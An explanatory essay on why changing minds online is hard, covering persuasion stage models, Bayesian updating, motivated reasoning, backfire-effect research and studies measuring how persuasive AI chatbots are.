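# Why online persuasion is hard: facts, willingness to listen, and the prospects of persuasive AI

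## What changing a mind online involves

Online persuasion is the attempt to change what other people believe, favour or do through messages on the internet, such as forum replies, social network posts, advertisements and conversations with AI chatbots. Psychologists have run experiments on persuasion since the 1940s, and political scientists have long measured the effects of campaigns. In the past few years, both groups have begun studying AI systems, which can argue with anyone about almost anything at very little cost.

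In experiments, people do change their views when given facts and reasons. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) paid people to chat with an AI that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. The typical participant wrote only about a hundred words in all, but support for the policy was about 13 percentage points higher than among people who had watched an unrelated video, and about 5 points higher a month later. The chatbot was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that newer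 models also beat champion debaters and professional canvassers.

Arguments on the internet tend to go differently. One person posts the figures and links to the source, and the other disputes the source, changes the subject or stops replying. Hardly anyone writes back to concede. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in elections and on social media, found almost none, and attributed the gap between this and the experimental results to study participants having volunteered their attention. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. People on forums might change their minds without saying so, or the shifts in experiments might be too shallow to survive outside them.

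### Belief, attitude and action

Suppose Ruth thinks crime rose in her city last year. She favours a mayoral candidate who promises to hire more police, and she plans to vote for that candidate. On a local forum, a stranger replies to one of her posts with police statistics showing that crime fell.

Ruth's view about the crime rate is a belief, meaning something she takes to be true. *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion* (Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2021) treats beliefs as subjective probabilities, so Ruth can be 80% or 30% sure. Her liking for the candidate is an attitude, meaning how favorably or unfavorably she evaluates the candidate. Voting is an action. The statistics bear directly only on her belief.

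How much of a change in belief carries over depends on what else Ruth has in mind. Albarracín and colleagues give a formula, which goes back to the psychologist William McGuire, for how a conclusion C depends on a premise A:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A)

Say Ruth is 80% sure that crime rose in her city. She would be 70% confident that the city needs more police if crime had risen, and 50% confident if it had not, because she also thinks the police answer calls too slowly. Her overall confidence that the city needs more police is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 66%. Suppose she then sees statistics that lower her belief that crime rose from 80% to 30%. Her confidence that the city needs more police drops to 56%. It is reasonable for a 50-point drop in the first belief to lower the second by only 10 points, since crime was never her only reason for wanting more police.

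Attitudes are also only loosely related to behaviour. Albarracín and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.52 between the two, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The square of that figure, about a quarter, is the share of the variation in behaviour associated with attitudes.

Ruth's openness also involves three kinds of willingness. Willingness to engage is her readiness to read the reply, answer it and carry on. Willingness to revise is her readiness, once engaged, to change her view if the reasons are good. A person can have either without the other. Ruth may enjoy arguing and read every word with no intention of changing her view, while her neighbour would follow the evidence but never opens a political thread. The third kind is willingness to admit a change in front of other people, which psychologists have long distinguished from changing one's mind. *Attitude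 change* (Wood, 2000) reviews public and private attitude change separately, because approval and punishment from others affect what people express. A forum thread records only what Ruth is willing to post, so it may not show whether she has changed her mind.

### The steps a message has to pass

McGuire described persuasion as a series of steps. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* lists twelve, from exposure to the message to making the new position part of oneself. Each step depends on success at all the earlier ones. Six of them are enough for most purposes: the message has to reach Ruth, hold her attention, make sense to her, win her acceptance, stay in her memory and affect what she does.

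The losses at each step multiply, so the whole process is weaker than its weakest step, unlike the chain it is usually compared to. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for a post on a forum with 10,000 members.

| Step | Share who pass it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| See the post | 60% | 6,000 |
| Read it with attention | 50% | 3,000 |
| Understand it | 80% | 2,400 |
| Accept it | 40% | 960 |
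| Remember it when it matters | 50% | 480 |
| Act on it | 50% | 240 |

Even at the worst step, 40% of the people who reach it get through, yet only 2.4% of the members end up acting. The planners of VERB, an American campaign to get children exercising, used McGuire's model to keep their expectations realistic. According to *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, a campaign loses part of its audience at each stage and so needs very wide exposure before any effect on the population becomes measurable.

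The same table partly explains the puzzle. If those 10,000 people were paid to read the post carefully, 8,000 would understand it and 3,200 would accept it. That is 32%, compared with 9.6% on the forum, even though the post and the readers are the same. Real cases are messier because each share applies only to the people who got through the previous step, and those people select themselves. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, the paid participants seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who had come to the chatbot through an advertisement, so an acceptance rate from one group may not hold for the other.

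McGuire's sequence has a known weakness in the middle, because learning a message and changing an attitude can each happen without the other, as Petty and Briñol (2008) point out in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*. Albarracín and colleagues describe a field experiment on the checks of misleading political commercials that American news networks began to broadcast in 1992. It found that the checks did not change attitudes towards the candidates, even among viewers who understood them and liked getting them. People can also change their attitude without learning the message when they are barely thinking and agree because the speaker seems expert or the list of arguments looks long. When people do think, Petty and Briñol argue, their thoughts in response to the message matter more than what they remember of it. Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018), who tested a step-by-step model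 on an Australian obesity campaign in *From awareness to behaviour*, note that campaigns commonly use such models but researchers rarely test them. Comprehension should therefore not be treated as a strict requirement for persuasion, but exposure should, since a message that never reaches Ruth cannot affect her.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller used fewer steps and said more about who passes them. In his model, people receive messages, accept some of them, and sample from those when asked their opinion. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout, the model assumes that people receive more messages about an issue the more closely they follow it, and that they resist arguments that clash with their political leanings only if they know enough to notice the clash.

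Together these assumptions mean that persuasion can work best on people who pay moderate attention to politics. Suppose people who ignore politics receive 10% of messages and accept 80% of those, while devoted followers receive 90% and accept 10%. A message would then persuade 8% of the first group and 9% of the second, but 25% of the people in between, who receive half and accept half of those. The regulars in a political forum are mostly devoted followers, so they are hard to persuade even though messages reach them easily.

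In Zaller's model, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe it, people answer survey questions by averaging the considerations that come most readily to mind. Someone who has just spent ten minutes reading about tuition fees has those arguments in mind, so part of any change measured right away may come from the arguments being fresh. In a rival account, which the handout *Two Broad, Basic Information Processing Models in Political Science* credits to Lodge and colleagues, people update a running opinion as they read and then forget the reasons, so the change can last after they have forgotten the facts that caused it. Zaller's later essay *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* defends the core of his model but concedes that his earlier book gave too little weight to opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape and that citizens may not be able to put into words for a survey.

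### How to read an experiment

People's views drift for many reasons, including the news and answering the same question twice. Experiments account for this with a control group, whose members go through everything except the message being tested. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so that the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them comes from the message. In the tuition study, the control group watched the unrelated video.

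That study was a survey experiment, in which researchers recruit participants, usually for pay, randomly assign them a message or conversation, and question them afterwards. The weakness of this method is what communication researchers call forced exposure. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a randomized study of whether patients pick up brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, points out that in most communication research, participants attend to the material because of the research setting rather than the material itself. The waiting-room study was a field experiment, meaning the randomization took place in people's ordinary surroundings.

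A survey experiment can measure acceptance well but provides almost no information about reach. A field experiment's result includes the losses at every step up to the outcome it measures, so a result near zero doesn't show which step failed. Nobody has a reliable way to convert one kind of result into the other. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in the team's survey would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median guess was 14%, and the guesses ranged from 1% to 60%.

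Studies mostly report results in one of two units. A percentage-point effect is the difference between the treated group and the control group. It can be a difference in the share of people who hold a view. If 40% of the control group and 53% of the treated group support a policy, the effect is 13 points. This is a net figure, so 15 people in a hundred may have moved towards the policy while 2 moved away. The effect can also be a difference in average position on a scale from 0 to 100. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversations with AI moved attitudes by about 10 points on such a scale. Simon compares this to walking into a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. An average of 10 could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in five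 moved by 50.

Results on scales of other lengths need converting. Chen and colleagues also averaged three questions about college costs, each answered from 1 to 5, and the chatbot's effect on that average was 0.363. The scale spans four points, so this is about 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance, was 0.027 on the original scale, so two standard errors either way give a plausible range of roughly 0.31 to 0.42.

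An effect in standard deviations is the difference between groups divided by the normal spread of answers, so studies that use different scales can be compared. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 28, about two-thirds of people fall within 28 points of the average. A shift of 10 points is then 0.36 standard deviations, which puts the middle person in the treated group above about 64% of the control group. This change is real but would be hard to spot in any single person.

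### What is different about arguing on the internet

Ruth can close the tab at any time and lose nothing, whereas a paid participant who leaves a study early loses the fee. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, that offered a dollar for chatting with their bot. Of the 8,253 people it reached, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. The people who leave are probably not a random selection. Albarracín and colleagues report that people given a choice of information prefer what they already agree with, by 0.36 standard deviations on average.

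Most internet arguments also have an audience, which mainly affects what people will admit. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) describes a theory in which people who weigh a message may want to be accurate, to defend a position they hold, or to manage the impression they make. Ruth has more reason to defend herself and look consistent in front of the whole forum than she would if she were filling out a questionnaire alone. The audience can be persuaded too, but the thread doesn't show when silent readers change their minds.

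Short messages make understanding and acceptance harder. A two-line reply can deny that crime rose but seldom has room to explain why Ruth thought it had. Albarracín and colleagues note that bare denials work less well than corrections that supply another explanation. Length seems to matter for AI systems too. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, coached human experts could match the AI when it was limited to human speed and message length.

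The other party online is usually a human stranger, and people tend to argue back against a human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to an AI that was trying to change their mind, though some believed it was a person. Those participants argued back more, which led them to produce new reasons for the view they already held, and they changed their minds less. When participants were told to try to persuade their partner, they argued with the AI too, and the AI's persuasive advantage shrank. Many people on forums are already trying to persuade others without being told to. In the tuition study, however, it made no detectable difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

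Finally, Ruth cannot tell why the stranger is posting. The stranger could be a concerned neighbour, the rival candidate's staff or a bot. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, explain that warning people of a persuasion attempt tends to make them more resistant when it threatens a view they hold, although some people shift their view beforehand to avoid the embarrassment of being persuaded. Petty and Briñol report that people read a message more carefully when they are unsure whether to trust its author, but that doubt about the source lowers their confidence in their own conclusions. In one of their experiments, people read strong arguments for phosphate detergents and afterwards learned that the author was either a government consumer agency or a phosphate manufacturer. Both groups had equally favourable thoughts about the arguments, but those who were told it was the manufacturer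 trusted their thoughts less and were less persuaded. Ruth could likewise find the crime figures convincing at first, then become less sure when she wonders who posted them.

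## Theories of why people revise beliefs or keep them

Ruth's second thoughts about who posted the crime figures could be sound reasoning, though they may look like an excuse for keeping her old view. How much a statement should persuade a listener depends on who makes it and why. Theories of belief change differ mainly over how much of people's stubbornness comes from honest doubts like hers, and how much from wanting to be right, wanting to win, or never having listened.

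### How far evidence should move a listener

The usual yardstick is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives the correct new belief for someone who holds a certain belief and then meets some evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To update, one multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

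odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if true) ÷ P(evidence if false)

Omar posts on the same forum as Ruth and thinks there is only a 10% chance that crime fell. (This example assumes it either rose or fell.) He reads the stranger's reply with the police statistics. He thinks a stranger who looked into the matter would report figures like these 80% of the time if crime had fallen and, because people misread tables, 20% of the time if it had risen. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. His odds that crime fell go from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

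Omar still thinks crime probably rose, and would say so if anyone in the thread asked him, but his confidence has fallen by 21 points. Ruth's larger drop in the earlier example, from 80% sure that crime rose to 30%, would take evidence with a ratio of about 9.

Now suppose Omar gives even odds that the stranger works for a campaign and would post reassuring figures whatever the truth. The chance of seeing the post is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if crime fell, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it rose. The ratio falls to 1.5, and Omar's probability that crime fell reaches only 14%. If he instead believes that city hall floods the forum with cheerful statistics mainly in bad years, the post is more likely when crime has risen, and reading it should make him surer that it did.

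| What Omar thinks of the stranger | Chance of the post if crime fell | Chance if crime rose | Ratio | Omar's new belief that crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but fallible | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Even odds of being a campaigner | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Certainly a campaigner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Posts good news mainly in bad years | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5% |

Distrust also limits the effect of repetition. If the suspected campaigner posts three separate figures, all showing a fall, their combined ratio is 1.5, the same as for one. An unbroken run of favourable figures suggests campaigning, because an honest person would sometimes find one that pointed the other way. Six independent strangers, each as suspect as this one but with their own evidence, would bring Omar's confidence to 56%.

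People tend to revise their beliefs less than the rule requires. In experiments that the psychologist Ward Edwards reported in 1968, people considered two bags of chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue, the other with 300 red and 700 blue. Twelve chips were drawn from one of the bags, each replaced before the next draw, and 8 were red and 4 blue. People then estimated the probability that this was the mostly red bag. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four extra reds therefore raise the odds from even to about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Most people said about 70%, which is what a single red chip would justify.

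Edwards concluded that people revise their opinions in the right direction but by too little, a tendency psychologists call conservatism (unrelated to politics). Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, notes that later experiments with partly informative signals have consistently found the same thing. People may start from 50% and adjust too little, or noise in memory may blur the evidence. Edwards's subjects had no reason to distrust the evidence, which was poker chips drawn from a bag. In an online argument, a small shift could come from conservatism or from doubts about the speaker, and the size of the shift doesn't show which.

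### When reasonable people move apart

Two people with opposite views sometimes both grow surer after seeing the same evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that this can follow from Bayes' rule, although many psychologists had taken it as proof of irrationality. In one of the paper's examples, Smith and Jones leave a chess game unfinished, and Alice and Bob see the board and agree that white is ahead. Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player because she believes Smith is playing white, while Bob believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

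If Alice and Bob agreed on how probable the evidence was under each answer, they would move in the same direction, however far apart they started. This is called parallel updating. They can move in opposite directions only when they disagree about another fact that affects what the evidence means, as they do about who has the white pieces.

Jern and colleagues used this to reinterpret the best-known experiment on the subject. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that executions deter crime and one finding that they don't. Afterwards each side was more convinced. In the reinterpretation, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and 80% sure that most experts think otherwise. She assumes that studies are right 90% of the time when the experts are right, but that researchers' biases could tip them either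 way when the experts are wrong. Two studies would usually agree if the experts were right, so a split result is a small sign that they are wrong. By Jern and colleagues' numbers, reading both studies should take Alice from 80% to about 88%. Bob, who starts with the opposite beliefs, should go from 20% to about 12%.

Nobody knows whether the people in the 1979 experiment thought like this, and Jern and colleagues don't claim that they did. Their own experiment controlled more of what participants assumed. They asked 417 people to judge which of two classes of disease a patient had, showed them how common each of four diseases was, and then gave them two contradictory test results. For some participants, one result pointed to a much rarer disease and so was probably a mistake, so they should have become surer of their first diagnosis. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely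 to be right, 43% of this group did become surer, compared with 22% of a control group. Without that question, the group's most common response was to become less sure. People's reasoning partly fit the rule, but many didn't follow it.

This changes how one should see the common habit, in online arguments, of responding to a statistic by attacking its source. Ruth may think that the police record fewer crimes when the mayor is up for re-election. If so, a sharp fall in recorded crime gives her little reason to think that crime fell. She and the stranger really do disagree about how reliable the police are, so posting more police statistics won't help.

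This account can't show that predictable polarization is rational. As Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*, the standard Bayesian assumptions require a person's present belief to match her estimate of what she will rationally believe later. For example, before opening the thread, Omar has a 26% chance of finding the figures, which would raise his belief to 31%, and a 74% chance of not finding them, which should lower it to just under 3%. The weighted average is 10%, his starting belief. So a standard Bayesian can never expect her opinion to shift, on average, in a particular direction. Ordinary people often can, for example when they join a forum full of partisans and have a fair idea of what a year there will do to them. Dorst's essay *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* identifies ideological sorting as a source of such predictable shifts. Dorst still thinks that polarization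 can be rational, but only on different assumptions.

### Wanting a particular answer

People also care which answer turns out to be true. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as being more likely to reach the conclusions one wants. The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the modern version of the idea in 1990, distinguishing the goal of being accurate from a directional goal, which is the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. She also argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they have to find a justification that seems reasonable to them. For example, someone who wants to believe that crime rose, despite statistics showing that it fell, might tell himself that nobody reports burglaries any more. On this view, evidence persuades people when they can't find a plausible excuse to dismiss it.

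A directional goal can affect which information people look for, how good they think it is, and how hard they try to refute it. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) reviews research on all three. In one experiment it describes, Republicans rated an argument about oil drilling as weak when it had a Democratic label and as better when it had a Republican one, and Democrats did the reverse. In another, people spent longer on information about an energy law when the opposing party had endorsed it, which suggests that they were looking for faults, and they ended up opposing the law. Bayes and colleagues find that people usually just dismiss unwelcome information, and that it seldom strengthens their existing view.

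Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people are mostly protecting their place among other people. Ruth's opinion about policing has almost no effect on policing, but if all her friends support the same candidate, she could lose some of them by changing her mind. Kahan calls the resulting bias identity-protective cognition. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* applies the same reasoning to climate change, gun control, nuclear power and the HPV vaccine, but expresses doubt that many ordinary people define themselves by ideology. Political outlook matters because it is a decent guide to a person's group ties.

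Kahan's theory suggests that people who reason well should be especially good at defending their group's position. The evidence is mixed. Bayes and colleagues cite an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change moved every group except the more knowledgeable Republicans. In *Bayesian or biased?*, however, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct Bayesian answer on political questions, and there was little sign that analytic thinking made bias worse. Political knowledge is different from careful thinking, and it may be the source of the counterarguments.

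### Can experiments tell motives from honest doubt?

A Republican who finds an argument less convincing because a Democrat made it may be defending her party, or she may have concluded over the years that Democrats are unreliable on energy. In the second case, she is using a lower likelihood ratio, as Omar did with the suspected campaigner. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that neither of the usual experimental designs clearly separates these explanations. Researchers either describe the same study to everyone but vary its findings, or present the same information but vary who endorses it. Both changes affect more than the reader's motives, since people can reasonably suspect the method behind a surprising finding or doubt a claim endorsed by someone they distrust.

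Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, took a similar view of climate research. They argued that people who reject the scientific consensus could be trying to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible. They concluded that most experiments could not show how common motivated reasoning is, not that it is rare.

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows mathematically that, under a natural way of modelling the two goals, everyone with a directional motive has a fully Bayesian twin whose beliefs would be identical after any evidence. Suppose the evidence Omar has seen justifies a 20% belief that crime fell, but his loyalty to Ruth's candidate lowers it to 10%. His twin reached 10% without any such motive. If both then see evidence that is four times as likely if crime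 fell as if it didn't, both move to 31%, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them update. The result is equally a problem for people who defend human rationality. A Bayesian explanation is always available, so finding one is poor evidence that someone had no directional motive. This applies to the death penalty experiment too.

Thaler avoided this problem by using messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on topics such as crime, refugees and climate change, giving for each a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the number was too high or that it was too low, and had to judge whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Because they had called the two directions equally likely, the message's direction should not have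 affected their trust in the source. Yet they thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that didn't. The standard error was 0.6 points, the pattern appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler replicated the main results a year later with new participants.

Motivated reasoning exists, but the bias Thaler measured is modest. If trust averaged 50%, a gap of 9 points would mean that a welcome conclusion counts as extra evidence with a ratio of about 1.2, and an unwelcome one counts against by the same amount. In the example of Omar and the honest stranger, this bias would leave Omar at 27% instead of 31%. His suspicion that the stranger was a campaigner made a much bigger difference. The 9-point gap is an average, though, and the bias was larger for stronger partisans.

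In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) tested for motivated reasoning using ordinary political information. Their test relied on Bayes' rule, under which the order of information makes no difference, just as multiplying by 4 and then by 1.5 gives the same result as multiplying by 1.5 and then by 4. They showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans real ballot proposals, such as a 2024 plan for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Everyone saw a reason for or against each proposal and a list of politicians on either side, but some saw the politicians first. If party loyalty distorts how people read reasons, it should do so more when they already know which side their party is on. The endorsements had more than twice the influence of a favourable reason, but seeing them first made no difference.

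Little and Nunnari then left out the parties and assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. The gap was nearly 12% among people who knew their side beforehand. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed the conclusions people drew from the same facts.

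These results don't quite fit with Thaler's, since Thaler's participants showed a partisan bias without having to argue anything. This may be because they had nothing else to base their answers on, so a slight preference could sway them, whereas Little and Nunnari's participants had reasons to consider. Two other large experiments, in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, are consistent with this explanation. Information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. We would expect this if people mostly use their party's position as a substitute for knowing about the policy.

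### Reasoning as something people do to each other

Little and Nunnari's second result fits a theory that the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber published in 2011. They think reasoning evolved for arguing with others, both to persuade them and to decide when to be persuaded. This would explain why people are so bad at criticising their own ideas, which is puzzling if reasoning is a tool for finding the truth on one's own, as most accounts hold. Someone making a case can save effort by offering the first passable reason that comes to mind and improving it only if the other person objects. Listeners have reason to be more demanding, because they are misled if they accept bad arguments.

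Mercier, Emmanuel Trouche and others tested this by having people solve reasoning problems and justify their answers. The researchers later showed them one of their own justifications as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong. People evidently can spot a poor argument but tend not to examine their own arguments as critically.

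The theory gives some reason for hope, because demanding listeners should still accept good arguments. Discussion between people who disagree can work better than private thought, since each person finds holes that the other missed. Dutilh Novaes, in *Can arguments change minds?*, reports that research on group problem-solving supports this for questions with a demonstrable answer, such as those in mathematics or logic. There is no conclusive evidence that discussion reliably helps with questions of value and judgement. Ruth and Omar's disagreement over the crime rate is close to the first kind of question, and the one over how many police to hire is closer to the second, though a forum thread will usually mix the two.

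It is less clear that motivated reasoning evolved to help people persuade others. The forum post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* objects that people deceive themselves when there is no one to persuade, and that they invent excuses even when admitting fault and apologising would plainly serve them better. This is a fair objection to the evolutionary explanation, but the narrower claim that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own doesn't depend on that explanation.

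### Who gets a hearing

Everyone in the experiments above saw the argument. Dutilh Novaes, a philosopher, thinks that accounts which look only at the force of an argument leave out earlier stages of persuasion. Her model begins, as McGuire's does, with getting the listener's attention. The listener then has to choose this speaker over others competing for the same time, which depends on whether the speaker seems competent and well-meaning. The listener considers what the argument says only after that, and may still refuse to change her mind. The quality of the argument matters mainly at this last stage, which is also where motivated reasoning can make the listener unwilling to revise her beliefs. The earlier stages determine whether she is willing to engage with the argument at all.

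Her main example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation known for picketing funerals with homophobic signs. Phelps-Roper went to state schools, where she presumably met more tolerant views, but they had little effect on her. In 2009 she joined Twitter to spread the church's message and got into long arguments with opponents, including David Abitbol, a web designer in Jerusalem. The exchanges were hostile at first but gradually became friendly. She began to care what these people thought of her, and some knew the Bible well enough to point out inconsistencies in the church's teaching. She left the church in November 2012.

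Dutilh Novaes also describes Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family. After fellow students discovered this and shunned him, a few Jewish students invited him to their Friday dinners. Some of them argued with him about race and IQ, answering the studies he cited with newer and better ones. He gave up his claims one at a time over a year or two and renounced the movement in 2013.

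Two conversions can't show how often arguments change minds, and Dutilh Novaes claims only that they sometimes do. She also admits that people may be wrong about what changed their own minds. Phelps-Roper and Black could have changed their views because they wanted to belong with their new friends, then used the arguments to justify the change. It is hard to say which came first for Phelps-Roper, since she already doubted the church's predictions about the end of the world when she began talking to Jewish users. Still, the quality of the arguments alone can't easily explain her case, because she had met opposing views for years before any of them affected her.

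The Bayesian arithmetic helps explain why trust should affect whether people examine evidence at all. If Omar expects evidence from a stranger he distrusts to move him by about 4 points, he has little reason to spend ten minutes checking the links. Ignoring the post may be sensible, but he then loses the chance to find out that the stranger was honest. Phelps-Roper overcame this problem by arguing with the same people for years, but most people who argue online never meet again.

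### What each theory predicts for strangers online

| Theory | What should happen when a stranger posts good evidence | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | A private shift that shrinks with distrust and can reverse | Evidence that a dishonest person would find hard to produce |
| Conservatism | A shift in the right direction, but too small | More evidence from independent sources |
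| Motivated reasoning | Resistance where the conclusion is unwelcome or would cost the listener friends | Evidence that leaves no excuse, or a way to change one's mind without losing face |
| Argumentative theory | Weak opening arguments and sharp criticism of them, with good arguments winning if the exchange lasts | Several rounds of reply, and no side to defend |
| Attention and trust | No real hearing in most cases | Repeated contact with the same person |

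Some findings, such as that hostility makes persuasion harder, fit nearly all of these predictions and so can't help us choose between them. *The Fairest Test* reports that mild counterarguments made people less certain of deeply held views, while vitriolic ones hardened those views. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports that evidence changed partisans' minds less when the context was hostile. Insults could make persuasion harder because they threaten the listener's identity, turn a discussion into a contest, or are good evidence of the speaker's ill will.

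Changing the topic would be more informative. If motives are the main obstacle, Omar should listen to a stranger's advice about which router to buy but resist a stranger's argument about crime. If he just doesn't trust strangers, he should resist both. Paying people to read would further distinguish the theories. On Dutilh Novaes's account, most arguments fail before anyone has considered them, so paid readers should change their minds much more than people on a forum do. Payment doesn't make a conclusion more welcome, so if motivated reasoning is the main problem, paid readers should resist almost as much as anyone else.

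## Survey experiments that give people facts

In experiments on dozens of political issues, paid participants who read a correction ended up closer to the facts on average, even when the facts were embarrassing for their own side. For decades, the best-known studies had seemed to show that unwelcome evidence makes people hold their existing views more firmly, and many people came to see correcting others as pointless or even harmful. Larger experiments have since overturned that view, though the changes in belief are usually small and often fade.

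### Asking people whether they have changed

The pessimistic view draws heavily on an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979, in which 48 students read two invented studies of the death penalty with opposite findings. Guess and Coppock (2018) recount in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* that supporters of the death penalty reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed.

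Lord and colleagues got this result by asking the students how much their views had changed since the experiment began. That is hard to answer, because a student has to recall how strongly she held her view before reading, judge how strongly she holds it now, and compare the two. It is easier to report how the reading felt. Suppose Ruth's support for the death penalty is 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and she finds the study that contradicts her sloppy. If someone asks whether the reading changed her mind, she may say it made her surer. If someone just asks for her position again, she may say 6 again, or 5. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, thinks theories predicting a backlash confuse how people feel about a message with how it affects their views. People dislike messages that contradict them, but can still be persuaded by them.

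Measuring views before and after is better, but it can also show a backlash where there was none. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, attribute this to regression to the mean, in which people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time. Suppose the average belief in some myth is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, the correlation between people's first and second answers is only 0.4, and a correction lowers everyone's belief by 2 points. Without the correction, people who first answered 2 would move up to 4.4 on average, because they keep only 0.4 of their 4-point distance from the mean. With the correction they end up at 2.4, which is higher than their first answer, so the correction seems to have backfired. If the correlation were 0.85, they would end up at 0.6, and there would be no apparent backfire.

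A control group solves this problem, because its answers drift by the same amount. The 1979 experiment didn't have one, since every student read the same mixed evidence.

### Weapons in Iraq

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler popularized the term "backfire effect" for cases in which a correction strengthens people's belief in the claim it was meant to correct. They proposed that people might argue against unwelcome information so vigorously that they end up with more reasons for their old view than they started with.

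For the best-known experiment in *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) recruited 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest in autumn 2005. The students read a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active weapons programme just before the invasion. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but had hidden or destroyed them before American forces arrived.

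Conservatives who read the correction agreed with this more than conservatives who didn't. A newspaper report on an early draft, reproduced in Nyhan's *Corrections research in Washington Post*, gave the shares who agreed as 64% and 34%.

This evidence is thin. Only about 32 of the students, a quarter of the total, were right of centre. If half of them read the correction, the gap between 34% and 64% is about five students. The wording of the statement is also a problem, because it includes an explanation of why nobody found any weapons. A student who was sure that Iraq had weapons, and then learned that the inspectors had found none, could reasonably conclude that Iraq had hidden them. She would count as a case of backfire even though she had accepted everything in the correction.

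The effect was also hard to repeat. According to *Processing political misinformation*, when Nyhan and Reifler ran a second version of the experiment in 2006, the correction worked on conservatives. They suspected that the war had become less important to conservatives in the meantime. The correction still backfired among conservatives who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, but that is an even smaller group.

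In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) counts backfire effects in two of the five experiments he and Reifler reported in 2010, and complains that other people treated this as a general rule. For example, ABC News told its audience that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs. The 2010 paper claimed only that corrections may fail and can sometimes strengthen a false belief among the people most inclined to hold it.

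### Larger tests

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, also political scientists, tested how far the backfire effect extended. They corrected false or misleading claims by politicians of both parties and compared people who saw a correction with people who saw only the claim. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported on an early version of the study with 8,100 participants and 36 topics. Backfire appeared on only one topic, the weapons in Iraq, and disappeared with simpler wording, which fits the suspicion that the original wording was partly responsible.

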